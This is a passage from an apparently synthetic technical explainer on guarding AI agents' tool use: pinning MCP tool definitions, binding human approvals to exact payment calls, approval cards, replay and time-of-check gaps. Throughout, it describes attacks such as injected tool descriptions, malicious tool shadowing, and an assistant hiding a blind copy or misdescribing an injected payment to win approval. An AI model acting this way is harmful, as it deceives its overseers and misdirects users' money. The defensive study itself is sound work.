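| Part of the entry | For the payment tool | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The bank's server at its known web address | Another server offers a tool of the same name |
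| Version | 2.3 | The publisher has released something else |
| Definition digest | A fingerprint of the name, description, arguments and labels | The text that the model or the user reads has changed |

The runtime computes the digest from a canonical form of the tool's definition, with the fields in a fixed order and fixed spacing. It stores the digest when the user allows the tool and recomputes it whenever it fetches the list again. The tool stays allowed as long as the two digests match. If they differ, the old permission no longer applies and the runtime treats the tool as new, ideally marking the changed words so that the user doesn't have to read everything again.

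*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* recommends this check and compares it to checks in package managers and phones. Package managers, which install software components, pin a digest of each package's content, so a package must match the digest as well as the name. Phones prompt users again when an app's update declares new capabilities. The paper also recommends tying permissions to the server a tool comes from. Otherwise a malicious server could offer its own `read_file`, and the assistant might send it a request meant for the built-in tool of that name.

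An open-source program, mcpseal, already does much of this. It records a digest of each approved tool in a file and blocks the tool if its definition changes. It lists the tool's name, description and expected arguments as the fields it covers, but not its labels, so a server could presumably relabel a tool as read-only without changing the digest. That would matter to any runtime that bases its approvals on labels.

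A formal proposal, SEP-1766, would require every MCP server to publish a digest for each tool. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that builds on the protocol, the proposal was still open on May 1, and the July specification has no digest field. A runtime can already compute its own digest from the definition it receives. It probably should do so even if the proposal is adopted, because a malicious server could change a tool and keep publishing the old digest.

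A digest of the definition doesn't detect changes to the program behind it. If the bank's server starts sending payments somewhere else while the definition stays the same, the digest still matches. The runtime can also pin a digest of the installed files for a program on the user's computer, but it can't inspect a remote server this way.

Pinning a tool's version number doesn't guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends the same test requests to a tool at different times and scores the difference between the answers from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). During the study, four servers had to be reinstalled at the versions on record. Three tools then behaved differently, with scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80, possibly because a version number fixes a program but not always the other components it loads.

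Testing a tool's behavior can also raise false alarms. A weather tool gives a new answer every hour because the weather changes. In *ProbeID*, counting any difference would have flagged 12 tools after a day, but only four had changed by more than their normal variation. Payment tools are also hard to test this way, because one can hardly make real transfers just to try them out.

The larger objection to pinning is the amount of reviewing it creates. If developers eventually modify a third of all tools, as *MCPEvol-Bench* suggests, most of the alarms will be about corrected spelling and clearer instructions. Re-checking only the servers with a history of changes did poorly when *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tested it on registry text. Re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught only about 10% of those whose description changed next, partly because roughly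 half of the changes were on servers too new to have a history. A digest check covers every tool and takes almost no computation, but a person has to spend time reading the results.

A runtime could reduce that work by sorting the changes. If an update only removes an argument or lowers the largest payment the tool accepts, the runtime could keep the permission without asking the user, much as Progent accepts changes that narrow its policy. Changes to the tool's description are harder to approve automatically, because the model may treat a new sentence as an instruction even if it looks like better documentation to a person.

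### When does blocking pay?

Five quantities are enough for a rough comparison between allowing a new tool and blocking it until the user reviews it. Let p be the chance that the tool is harmful and L the loss if it is. Let c be the loss from the time and effort spent on a review, d the loss from the delay when the tool is harmless, and q the chance that the user reviews a harmful tool and allows it anyway.

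Allowing the tool at once costs pL on average. Blocking it first costs c for the review and (1 − p)d for the delay, and still leaves an expected loss of pqL from harmful tools that get past the user. Blocking is therefore better when

p(1 − q)L > c + (1 − p)d.

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the user pays for it. With invented figures of p = 0.01, L = 2,000 dollars, c = 2 dollars and d = 3 dollars, the right side is 2 + 0.99 × 3 = 4.97 dollars. The left side depends on the user:

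| | Allow at once | Block, q = 0.5 | Block, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and delay | 0 | $4.97 | $4.97 |
| Remaining expected loss | $20.00 | $10.00 | $18.00 |
| Total per tool | $20.00 | $14.97 | $22.97 |
| Loss prevented | – | $10.00 | $2.00 |

With these figures, blocking new tools first saves about 5 dollars per tool for a user who catches half of the harmful ones. A user who catches only a tenth loses about 3 dollars per tool, because the review and delay cost the same but prevent very little harm. Blocking first is worth it only for users who catch at least about a quarter of the harmful tools (q ≈ 0.75 or lower).

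A company might respond by having one expert review each tool for everybody. If a hundred people share the cost, c falls to 2 cents per person. But if q stays at 0.9, blocking is still the worse choice, because the delay alone costs $2.97 and the review prevents a loss of only $2. For blocking to be the better choice, the expert must also be better at spotting harmful tools.

The answer is also sensitive to p. Hundreds of malicious skills among more than a million would suggest a value well below 0.01, although the counts come from different dates and the first includes only detected skills. At p = 0.001, even a user who never made a mistake would prevent only 2 dollars of loss per tool, and blocking would be worthwhile only if the possible loss were at least about 5,000 dollars. A payment tool might cause a loss that large, but a weather tool would not. These numbers therefore make it hard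 to justify a single default for all tools.

The formula understates the case for blocking because it assumes that the user reviews every new tool. Many new tools are ones the user will never want, and a blocked tool that nobody asks for needs no review and delays nothing. If the user wants one new tool in five, then even with q = 0.9, blocking costs 0.2 × 22.97, or about 4.60 dollars per tool, against 20 dollars for allowing everything. This comparison assumes that a harmful tool does its damage whether or not the user wanted it. That is plausible when the danger lies in the tool's description or in an injected instruction that calls it, but less plausible when the tool is merely badly written and never gets used.

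Other omissions point in the opposite direction. A nervous user will refuse some harmless tools and lose their benefits. And q depends on the default, because users who are asked about every trivial change will probably get used to clicking "allow". New and changed tools may therefore need different blocking settings. A change by a known publisher is presumably less likely to be harmful than a tool from a stranger, and a user can check it faster if shown only the altered words.

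### What current products do

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or network addresses the assistant can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the assistant works, and fourteen accept rules the user writes in advance. Any of these controls could enforce a default for new tools, but a product can have them whether new tools start out blocked or allowed. For example, it can ask for approval before each shell command and still accept any tool a server adds.

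Wang and colleagues give two examples of opposite defaults, both programs for writing code. Aider is open from the start and has no sandbox (a closed-off environment that confines what a program does). OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access. They consider the open approach frictionless but prone to incidents, and the closed one safe but obstructive. These defaults govern what the assistant can reach rather than which tools it can call, though the two overlap. For example, a new tool that runs inside a container without a network can't send the user's mail anywhere, regardless of its description.

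*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post, describes how the command-line version of Codex uses the labels on MCP tools to decide which calls need approval. This is close to the design that allows reading and asks about the rest. It also has the weakness that Xu and colleagues measured, although they did not test Codex. Vaughan warns that the limits of the labels leave security gaps, which users have to close through their own configuration.

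Another coding assistant, Cursor, appears to hold back new tools for a more mundane reason. In *MCP*, a feature request on its forum, a user complains that the command-line version ignores notices of a changed tool list, so new tools become available only after a restart. The user wants this fixed so they can start with one small tool and load others when needed, which leaves more room in the prompt. The delay adds little security, because restarting doesn't require anyone to review the new tools. The user's plan is also hard to reconcile with the July specification, which forbids a server from changing its list as a side effect of another request.

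*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (March 2026) evaluated how production clients check tool descriptions and found effective controls in some and a need for improvement in others. *MCP-38*, published the same month, states that current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes, but that may be too sweeping. The default depends on the particular product and sometimes on its settings, so users can't infer it from an assistant's support for the protocol.

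A strict default may also loosen over time. Wang and colleagues observe that each click on "always allow" widens what the assistant may do, and that the systems offer no principled way to narrow it again. After a few months, an assistant that started out closed may have much the same access as one that started out open, though its user will have approved each expansion.

Wang and colleagues present Aider and Codex as illustrations of a dilemma, not as a measured comparison. A direct comparison of the two defaults would give similar users the same new and changed tools, including a few harmful ones, and record under each default how many harmful tools came into use, how much legitimate work was held up, and how much time reviews took. Without such figures for a particular group of users, one can use the inequality to work out which way a change in q or L pushes the answer, but not which default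 those users should have.

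## What exactly does an approval approve?

An assistant with a payment tool still needs the user's approval to make a payment. Clicking "Approve" can permit one transfer or every transfer for the rest of the day, depending on what the runtime records the user as having approved.

| What the approval covers | What the user agrees to | What else it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A session | "Work on my invoices" | Any payment or email until the session ends |
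| A tool | "Use the payment tool" | A payment of any amount to anyone |
| A description | "Pay the supplier's invoice", in the assistant's words | Any call that the assistant describes that way |
| An exact call | 500 dollars to the supplier's account, with every other argument fixed | Nothing |

Products differ in what an approval covers. According to Wang and colleagues, Gemini CLI and Codex ask the user to expand the area in which the assistant may work. ChatGPT Actions and LangChain, a framework for building assistants, ask at each call, but about the tool rather than the literal command. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that coverage can also vary within one product. Claude Code in its default mode and Cursor apply fairly fine limits to their built-in functions, but when the same function comes from an MCP server, they offer only "allow once" or "always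 allow" for the whole tool.

### The rule for payments

Banks faced a similar problem before assistants existed. As Kodathala and colleagues summarize them, the European Union's 2018 rules on remote payments require the code that authenticates the payer to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. An ordinary six-digit code from an authenticator app shows that somebody has the phone but isn't linked to an amount or payee, so whoever receives the code can use it for a different payment.

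Kodathala and colleagues give two conditions that an approval must meet to protect an action. An assistant under an attacker's control must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed into the assistant's own chat fails the first condition because the assistant can write there too. A code from an authenticator app fails the second because it isn't tied to a specific action.

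Simulations with a mock bank and mail server compared several kinds of approval. Changing the arguments after approval worked every time when the approval covered a whole session or used a one-time code, but never when it covered the full call. This result follows almost directly from the designs, since a runtime that doesn't record the arguments can't detect a change in them.

The payment rules can't be applied to assistants unchanged. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls them the closest precedent for approving an assistant's actions, but notes that they assume a user who deals directly with a trusted app. With an assistant, the software between the user and the bank proposes the payment and often draws the approval screen. Many actions also involve more details than an amount and a payee. An email has several recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and even a payment tool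 may have an argument that repeats the transfer every month.

### A record for one payment

To approve an exact call, the runtime needs a record of everything that could change what the call does. For the invoice, it could look like this:

| Field | Value for the payment | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account holder, identified from the login | One person's approval could release another person's money |
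| Assistant | This assistant, in this session | Another assistant could use the approval |
| Tool | The bank's payment tool, in the reviewed version | A different tool could receive the same arguments |
| Complete arguments | 500 dollars, once, today, memo "Invoice 1042" | The payment could repeat every month |
| Target | The supplier's account number | The money could go to another account |
| Data version | The invoice as the assistant read it; the saved payee entry | The approval could outlast the facts behind it |
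| Expiry | Ten minutes after the request | Someone could use the approval next week |

The target gets its own field even though it also appears among the arguments. A tool can accept recipients in more than one place, such as the "to" and "blind copy" fields of an email. Agent Step-Up, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, collects every recipient, account, web address and file path into one list, so that a check on recipients covers all of them.

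Other designs record much the same facts but arrange them differently. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time, and the evidence of where the request came from. Yu and colleagues use three groups: what may happen, who may carry it out and receive any secret that leaves storage, and how long the approval lasts and how often it can be used. For a request to view a dashboard, Vuppala, in Biometric Update, needs only the assistant, the user's account, the dashboard, and permission to submit one request. This shorter record loses little because such a request has hardly any arguments.

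Agent Step-Up has a place for every field in the table except the data version. It also records whether the user or the assistant started the action, but the approval screen marks this as unverified because only the assistant supplies it. The record excludes the assistant's own explanation of the payment.

### From the record to the transfer

The runtime then has to turn the record into something a phone can sign. A model may write the payee before the amount in one call and after it in the next, or write 500.00 instead of 500. As with tool definitions, a canonical form removes such differences. With amounts in cents and the fields in alphabetical order, part of the invoice record would always look like this:

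`{"amount":50000,"currency":"USD","memo":"Invoice 1042","repeat":"never"}`

Agent Step-Up also standardizes the values. It writes file paths out in full, converts email addresses to lower case, and stores a shell command as a list of arguments instead of a line of text. A call may contain at most one amount and one currency. Agent Step-Up then computes the digest with SHA-256, a standard fingerprint function.

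Yu and colleagues explain that the writing rules matter as much as the fingerprint function, because two faults can occur even if SHA-256 has no weakness. If two different payments have the same canonical form, an approval for one is also valid for the other. If two programs write the same payment in different ways, the user may approve something that the second program interprets differently.

Kodathala and colleagues found a mild case of the second fault in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers the way the programming language Python does. A checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. The mismatch causes a refusal rather than a wrong payment, but it still delays the user's invoice. Writing amounts as whole numbers of cents avoids the problem.

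With the digest in place, the payment goes through Agent Step-Up in these steps:

1. The assistant sends the proposed payment to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine and holds the bank credentials. The assistant has only a session token.
2. The gateway writes the record, computes the digest and checks its policy, which can allow the call, refuse it or require approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores the record and returns only an identifier to the assistant.
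3. The user opens the approval page on a phone. The gateway fills the page from the stored record.
4. The user approves with a passkey, a signing key that stays on the phone and that the user unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and marks the payment as approved.
6. The assistant asks again, quoting the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored payment.

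In step 4, the phone signs a value computed as

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g),

where H stands for writing the fields in canonical form and applying SHA-256. The tag names the protocol, h is the digest of the payment record, id identifies this approval, and n is a nonce. If the user chose to allow similar calls, g is the digest of that wider permission, and otherwise it is empty. One signature therefore fixes both the payment and the extent of the permission.

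Step 6 ensures that the action that runs is the one the user approved. The assistant doesn't have to repeat the payment details. If it sends them anyway and their digest doesn't match, the gateway refuses the call. The extra work is small, with a median of about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and about the same to check the signature.

Kodathala and colleagues also modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks by an opponent who controls the assistant and can send any message to the gateway. They checked 53 statements about the design and several weaker variants, and all came out as they expected, including those that they expected to be false. The central one is that no payment runs through an approval unless the user approved that payment beforehand. It rests on three assumptions:

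- The user decides from the trusted part of the approval page and not from the assistant's explanation.
- Nobody but the user can register the first passkey for the account.
- The page shows the same payment that it asks the phone to sign. Passkeys don't display what they sign, so the user has to trust the page.

Dropping any one of them let Tamarin find an attack. In one attack, the explanation mentions a payment of 5 to Alice, but the record contains a payment of 500 to the attacker. The user believes the explanation and approves. The signature is valid and covers the real payment, so the money is lost even though the cryptography worked. This kind of proof can't establish whether people read the page.

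### What earlier designs contributed

Agent Step-Up mostly combines existing parts carefully, and Kodathala and colleagues claim no new cryptography. Microsoft's toolkit already ties an approval to a digest of the whole action and uses up the approval when the action runs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign the contents of a shopping cart.

SUDP, the protocol from Yu and colleagues, is the closest relative. The assistant proposes an operation, the user authorizes it on a device the user trusts, and a separate program called the custodian carries it out. The user's device signs

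β = H(label, r, H(o)),

where o is the operation in canonical form, r is a single-use value from the custodian, and the label marks the purpose of the signature. If anyone alters the operation after the signature, the custodian computes a different β and rejects it.

SUDP also links the approval to the user's credentials, which the custodian stores encrypted. The same action that signs the operation produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt them, so a thief who copied the custodian's files would not get a usable bank credential. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway holds the credentials itself, which is simpler but makes the gateway a more valuable target.

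A user can also approve a list of operations in SUDP with one signature, but Yu and colleagues require the approval to fix every input that matters before the action begins, including the content of attachments. The invoice needs a payment and then an email with the bank's receipt attached, and the receipt doesn't exist until the payment has gone through. The user would therefore have to approve the email separately, or approve it in advance with an attachment that may vary within limits.

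Yu and colleagues measured their program's speed but did not test it against attacks or with users. Their proofs are also not machine-checked. Agent Step-Up includes a machine-checked model and attack experiments.

Companies may be more likely to start from OAuth, the standard behind the screens that let one app use an account in another. An ordinary OAuth permission is broad, such as "make payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the app request permission for one action on one resource, such as a single transfer to the supplier to pay the invoice. Vuppala recommends the extension but says the organization still has to decide what a user may delegate.

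The extension can be used with another standard that sends the approval request to the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues note two differences from their own design: the user's approval produces a token usable by anyone who holds it, rather than a signature over the details, and those details come from the system making the request. The approval can still be precise if the bank checks each transfer against the token, but how much it protects the user depends on whether the requesting system described the transfer accurately.

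### Who writes what the user reads

A perfect digest is little help if the user misunderstands the action. Suppose the assistant proposes to email the receipt to the accountant with a blind copy to a stranger, but tells the user only that it is sending the receipt to the accountant. The digest covers the blind copy, so the email that goes out matches what the user signed, even though the user didn't know about the stranger.

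For this reason, Agent Step-Up builds the approval page, which Kodathala and colleagues call a card, from the stored record. The title lists every recipient. Each value appears with its type, so two different calls never look the same. The card marks invisible characters and shows a warning when it shortens long text. It also keeps argument names supplied by the assistant separate from its own labels. If the card includes the assistant's explanation, the text appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

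To test this, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected action from AgentDojo. In each, the assistant requested the injected action but described it as the one the user wanted. When the card showed only this description, the attack succeeded in 54% of cases. With the trusted card, it succeeded in 3%, all of them actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

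The approver in this test was a program that compared what it saw with the user's task and never made a mistake. The figures therefore show how much information each card contains, not how often people would notice the problem. When the program believed the assistant's text wherever it appeared, 54% of attacks succeeded with either the trusted card or the description. Removing the explanation box from the trusted card reduced its rate to 5%. Keeping the box relies on users to ignore it when it contradicts the rest of the card.

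Showing only part of the call can also let more attacks through. One simulated approver looked at the most noticeable fields and missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed. When the assistant described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past this approver on a card showing only the payee and amount, compared with 6% on the full card.

Kodathala and colleagues then gave the approvals to 15 language models from nine companies. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar:

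| | Assistant's description only | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13–52% | 90–100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

All 15 models approved an email with a hidden blind copy when they saw only the description, but refused it when they saw the card. The lowest result with the card was 88%, for changes that replaced a visible value with another plausible one.

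The gap between the two cards is real, but the experiment makes it look as large as possible. Some descriptions contained no trace of the harmful part, and one harmful request had the same description as a harmless one, so no approver could have told them apart from the descriptions. A less thorough liar would leave more clues in the description. For example, when the description repeated a suspicious web address, the models caught 96% of such requests without the card.

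Most of the refusals of harmless requests were caused by placeholder text in the test material. The test requests avoided real content by using strings such as "<report placeholder>" in place of message bodies. These strings appeared on the card but not in the description, and the approver gave them as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards. Without those refusals, about 2% of harmless cards would have been refused. The placeholder can't account for the high detection rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss. But these refusals do show that a fuller card gives an approver more details to object to, including irrelevant ones.

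Removing the explanation box changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. None of these experiments included human subjects, so it is unclear whether people would ignore the box as easily.

Putting the card on a phone had no measurable benefit over showing the same trusted card on the assistant's own computer. The results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and the other three differed only because the version on the computer didn't offer standing grants. But none of the simulated attackers could alter the computer's screen, so the experiment didn't test whether a phone protects against that. A phone makes more sense when the user suspects that the computer might be compromised, or needs signed evidence of the approval later.

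#### An accurate card for the wrong step

An approval card for a single tool call can be accurate and still omit what makes the call harmful. Suppose the assistant copies private messages into a file named "receipt" and, several steps later, asks to email that file to the user's accountant. The card shows the right recipient and a plausible attachment, but not the earlier step that put private messages in the file.

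*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a card that adds this history. The card restates what the user asked for, identifies the exact action, and explains what the earlier steps and this one add up to. Eighty participants made 960 decisions, some with the card and others with a chronological log of the same evidence. They approved 24.2% of unsafe actions with the card and 32.5% with the log. They also understood the situation better and decided faster with the card.

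After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the better card (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), so an improvement is likely but not certain. The larger problem is that people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions with that card.

### When the data changes after the approval

The user approves the invoice at 10:00 and the runtime pays it at 10:05. In between, the supplier's saved account number could change, or the supplier could withdraw the invoice. The call is still the one the user approved, but the reason for approving it may be gone. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

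*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is an early study of the problem in assistants. It used 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. The study tested three defenses together: rewording the user's request, watching for risky pairs of calls, and merging such pairs into one operation. The share of runs with a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of two or three tasks out of 66.

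These tests used GPT-4o, so they are mainly of historical interest. Merging calls worked better than the overall figure suggests, cutting the average gap between check and use from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. A runtime can't merge two calls when a person must decide something between them. Human approval prevents some mistakes, but it widens the gap from seconds to minutes or hours.

To deal with the longer wait, the runtime stores a version number or digest of the data behind the decision and checks just before acting that it still matches. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying each human decision to the evidence the person reviewed, the version of the policy, and the path by which the system will act. The system can reuse the decision only if a test shows that the current evidence matches what the person reviewed.

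The difficulty is choosing what to check. If the payment call identifies the supplier by a saved name, the digest of the call stays the same when someone edits the account number saved under that name. The runtime therefore has to include the account number in the call or check the version of the saved entry. The bank balance changes all day but doesn't affect whether the supplier should get 500 dollars, so including it in the check would cancel the approval unnecessarily.

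A version check can also miss a correction that arrives in a separate message. Suppose the supplier notices a mistake and emails a corrected invoice for 450 dollars. The original attachment hasn't changed, so its digest still matches and the runtime pays 500. To catch this, the runtime has to check the current state, such as whether a newer invoice with the same number exists. It can usually get this from accounting software, but with a mailbox it has to run another search.

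Vuppala includes checks of this kind in his example of an employee asking for access to a dashboard. After the approval, the system that grants access reads the details from the stored record rather than from the assistant's message. It then confirms that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the employee has moved to another project, the system pauses and somebody reviews the request again.

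Data can still change in the short gap between the last check and the action. Only the receiving service can close this gap completely, by comparing the version and carrying out the action as one step. For example, the bank would accept the transfer only if the saved payee entry was still the version the user had seen.

### Approving more than one call

If the supplier sends an invoice every week, approving each payment becomes tedious, and the user may look for an "always allow" button. Such a standing grant is safe to the extent that it specifies which fields may change and by how much.

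In Agent Step-Up, the user can tick "allow similar" on a card. The gateway then builds the grant from the payment that the user has just approved:

| Field | Under the grant |
|---|---|
| Supplier's account | Fixed |
| Other recipients, file paths and web addresses | Fixed |
| Amount | May vary up to a limit |
| Free text, such as the memo | May vary up to a length |
| All other arguments | Fixed |
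| Number of uses, total amount and expiry | Limited |
| Session and tool | Fixed |

The card shows these limits, and the signature covers them. The defaults are too strict for a grant to be useful with this supplier. A grant lasts for one session, so it wouldn't cover next week's invoice if the assistant started a new one. The packaged policy also requires a fresh approval once a user's actions exceed 200 dollars within ten minutes, and no grant can override that, so a 500-dollar payment would always need its own approval unless someone changed the settings.

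Free text is the least certain part of the grant. A memo on a bank transfer can do little damage, but an assistant could put private information in the body of an email, which is also free text. The machine-checked proof covers the amount under a grant but not the text.

SUDP lets a grant cover anything from one use to unlimited uses before it expires. Yu and colleagues intend unlimited grants for actions that the user has marked as repeated and low-risk, such as reading an inbox. That may be too permissive for an assistant that also pays bills, because strangers can put instructions in the emails it reads.

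Conleash, Li and colleagues' system, groups calls by kind of risk instead of fixing each argument. It labels each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it, such as reading, writing or deleting. When it prompts the user for approval, it offers choices of different scope, such as this file, this folder or everything on the computer. A later call runs without a prompt only if all four labels fall within a permission the user has already given. The user can also limit a permission to particular files or recipients, and can write bans that later approvals cannot override.

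Conleash tracks sensitive data across steps. In one example, an assistant compresses a sensitive file and then tries to email the archive. The archive inherits the "sensitive" label, so a ban on sending sensitive files outside still applies.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions from six programmers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had previously allowed. "Always allow" for a whole tool caught none of the 291, as expected, because the user is never asked about that tool again. Conleash caught 278, but the researchers labeled the cases using Conleash's own definition of a boundary, which favors their system. The test is good evidence that Conleash applies its definition to real work, but weaker evidence that users would draw the same boundaries.

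In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Conleash then let 41.9% of calls through without asking. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, so a narrower version of that button seems sensible. The sample is small, and most participants used assistants every day.

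A language model assigns the four labels, and a mistake can cause a needless question or wrongly let a call through. Labelling takes 4.69 seconds per call, compared with about 8 milliseconds for the rule check, although Li and colleagues expect stored results to remove most of that delay. Conleash can't express time limits such as "allow for today". The labels don't record amounts either, so permission for a $500 payment to the supplier would probably also cover a payment of $5,000. Agent Step-Up's grants handle that case better, but Conleash is more useful for work with many similar files.

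Whether a grant helps also depends on who gives it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an assistant that tried to use a permission for a new recipient:

| Simulated approver | Attack succeeds without grants | Attack succeeds with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive but imperfect | 20% | 0% |
| Approves without reading 30% of the time | 30% | 70% |

Without grants, the email to the new recipient appeared as an ordinary card, and the attentive approver missed the change in a fifth of cases. A grant fixed the recipient, so the gateway caught the change. The careless approver sometimes approved a bad grant without reading it, and that approval also covered the grant's later uses. The researchers chose the error rates, so only the direction of the effects is informative. Grants had no effect in their AgentDojo tests, because no task there repeats a similar action.

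People may not want standing rules as much as designers expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants wrote their own rules and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140.

### What the tools for building assistants do

Most developers don't write their own approval system. They use the pause that comes with a framework, and users get whatever protection it provides. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such runtimes, running probes against nine and reading the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two of the ten have two separate ways to ask a person, and some have none that fits the test, so the researchers could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms:

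| Result | Mechanisms | What the approval guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, the MCP software kit for Python | The call that runs is the one the person approved |
| Partial | Google ADK | The same, provided that nobody tampers with the runtime's stored state |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before tool calls | The approval does not fix the arguments of the call that runs |

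The researchers rated the gap in CrewAI as minor. The gap in Agno had already been reported publicly, but only for versions up to 3.0.9. The researchers found it still present in 3.1.3, the latest release they measured.

An approval can also be tied to one exact action without clearly showing the user what that action is. The MCP software kit passed because the server keeps the arguments, so nothing can change them after the approval. But the server also writes the text of any question it asks the user through the protocol's form feature. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 produced identical requests. The specification directs sensitive questions to a separate web page. Google's payment protocol has a similar but smaller gap. It ties the approval to the merchant's identifier, but its sample card shows a name that the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the same.

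None of the runtimes that handle structured arguments provides developers with a trusted approval card, although OpenClaw's card makes invisible characters visible and limits the length. Developers can add what is missing by building the card from the call and storing the approved arguments where the assistant can't change them. The audit covered only what each runtime documents and provides by default, and it didn't include Claude Code, Cursor or the command-line version of Codex. Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual test procedures for these three but didn't run them.

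## How is an approval kept from being used again?

Approving the exact details of a payment doesn't limit how many times that payment can be made. If a user approves a transfer of 500 dollars to a supplier, a second transfer with the same amount, account and memo also matches the approval. Either an attacker or a dropped connection can cause this kind of replay.

### A nonce, an expiry and a status

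The basic defence is to give each approval a nonce, an expiry time and a status. The nonce is a value used only once, which lets the runtime detect a message it has already handled. The status changes from "approved" to "used" when the approved payment starts.

That change has to be atomic, which means that nothing else can happen between reading the old status and writing the new one. Suppose two helper agents present the same approval at almost the same moment, and the runtime reads and writes in separate steps:

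1. The runtime reads the status for helper A and finds "approved".
2. It reads the status for helper B and also finds "approved".
3. It writes "used" and pays for helper A.
4. It writes "used" and pays for helper B.

Both requests passed the check, and the supplier has 1,000 dollars. A database can prevent this with a conditional update, a single instruction that sets the status to "used" only if it is still "approved" and reports whether it changed anything. The database handles the two requests' updates one after the other, so only the first reports a change, and only the request that sent it may go on to the bank.

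Agent Step-Up makes the change this way. Kodathala and colleagues proved in their Tamarin model that each approval leads to at most one execution. Their central result depends on three assumptions about the user, the first passkey and the approval page, but this proof needs none of them. When they removed the status change from the model, only the single-use property failed.

Under SUDP's stricter rule, as Yu and colleagues specify it, the custodian uses up the nonce as soon as an approval arrives, even if a later check rejects the approval. An attacker therefore can't try one altered approval after another against the same nonce. The drawback is that a harmless fault, such as a badly formatted request, also forces the user to approve again.

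### How long an approval should last

There are two periods to set: how long a request waits for the user's answer, and how long the answer stays valid.

Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists typical waits of minutes for a question from an MCP server and months or years for an approval inside a long-running business process. In its expense claim example, the program waits seven days and then stops with an error, so an unanswered claim is never treated as approved. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. A long wait does little harm by itself, because nothing runs until somebody answers.

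The second period should usually be shorter, because once the user has approved, the payment can go out without further review. It has to give the runtime enough time to start the action, including ordinary delays, but should end before the facts behind the decision are likely to change. A bank transfer starts within seconds, so ten minutes is more than enough for the invoice. If the user approves a payment on Friday that is due on Monday, the runtime can either schedule the transfer with the bank at once or keep the approval until Monday and check the invoice again before paying.

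An expiry time limits how long an unused approval stays valid. It doesn't stop the approval from being used repeatedly before then, and a duplicate payment takes only a second.

### The same decision under a new token

Some runtimes turn the user's approval into a token, a short-lived pass that the payment tool accepts once. Suppose the runtime issues a token for the invoice and the bank pays, but the confirmation is lost and the call times out. The assistant can't tell that the payment went through, so it requests the payment again. The first token is used up, so the runtime issues a second one from the same approval. The payment tool accepts it because it is new. The supplier has now been paid twice, 1,000 dollars in total, even though each token was used only once.

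Xu and colleagues use the term "semantic replay" for cases where a system issues, admits or carries out an authorised action more times than the user allowed, even if each token can be used only once.

To see how often assistants ask again, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs per combination. They counted the runs in which the model proposed an equivalent call a second time:

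| What happened to the first call | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The assistant delegated the task or restarted | 24% |
| All runs | 39.8% (4,036 of 10,152) |

The rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%. A runtime that tracked only used tokens rejected every old token but then issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeat requests.

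These figures count requests, not double payments, and asking again is right if the first call never arrived. Some current models are also more careful than the table suggests. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the confirmation was lost after a timeout, because they usually checked what had happened before trying again. But the models were explicitly told to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models duplicated actions markedly more often, while the strongest were unaffected. If a runtime relies on the model to remember what it has done, the risk of duplicates therefore depends on the model and the wording of the request.

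### Counting the uses of a decision

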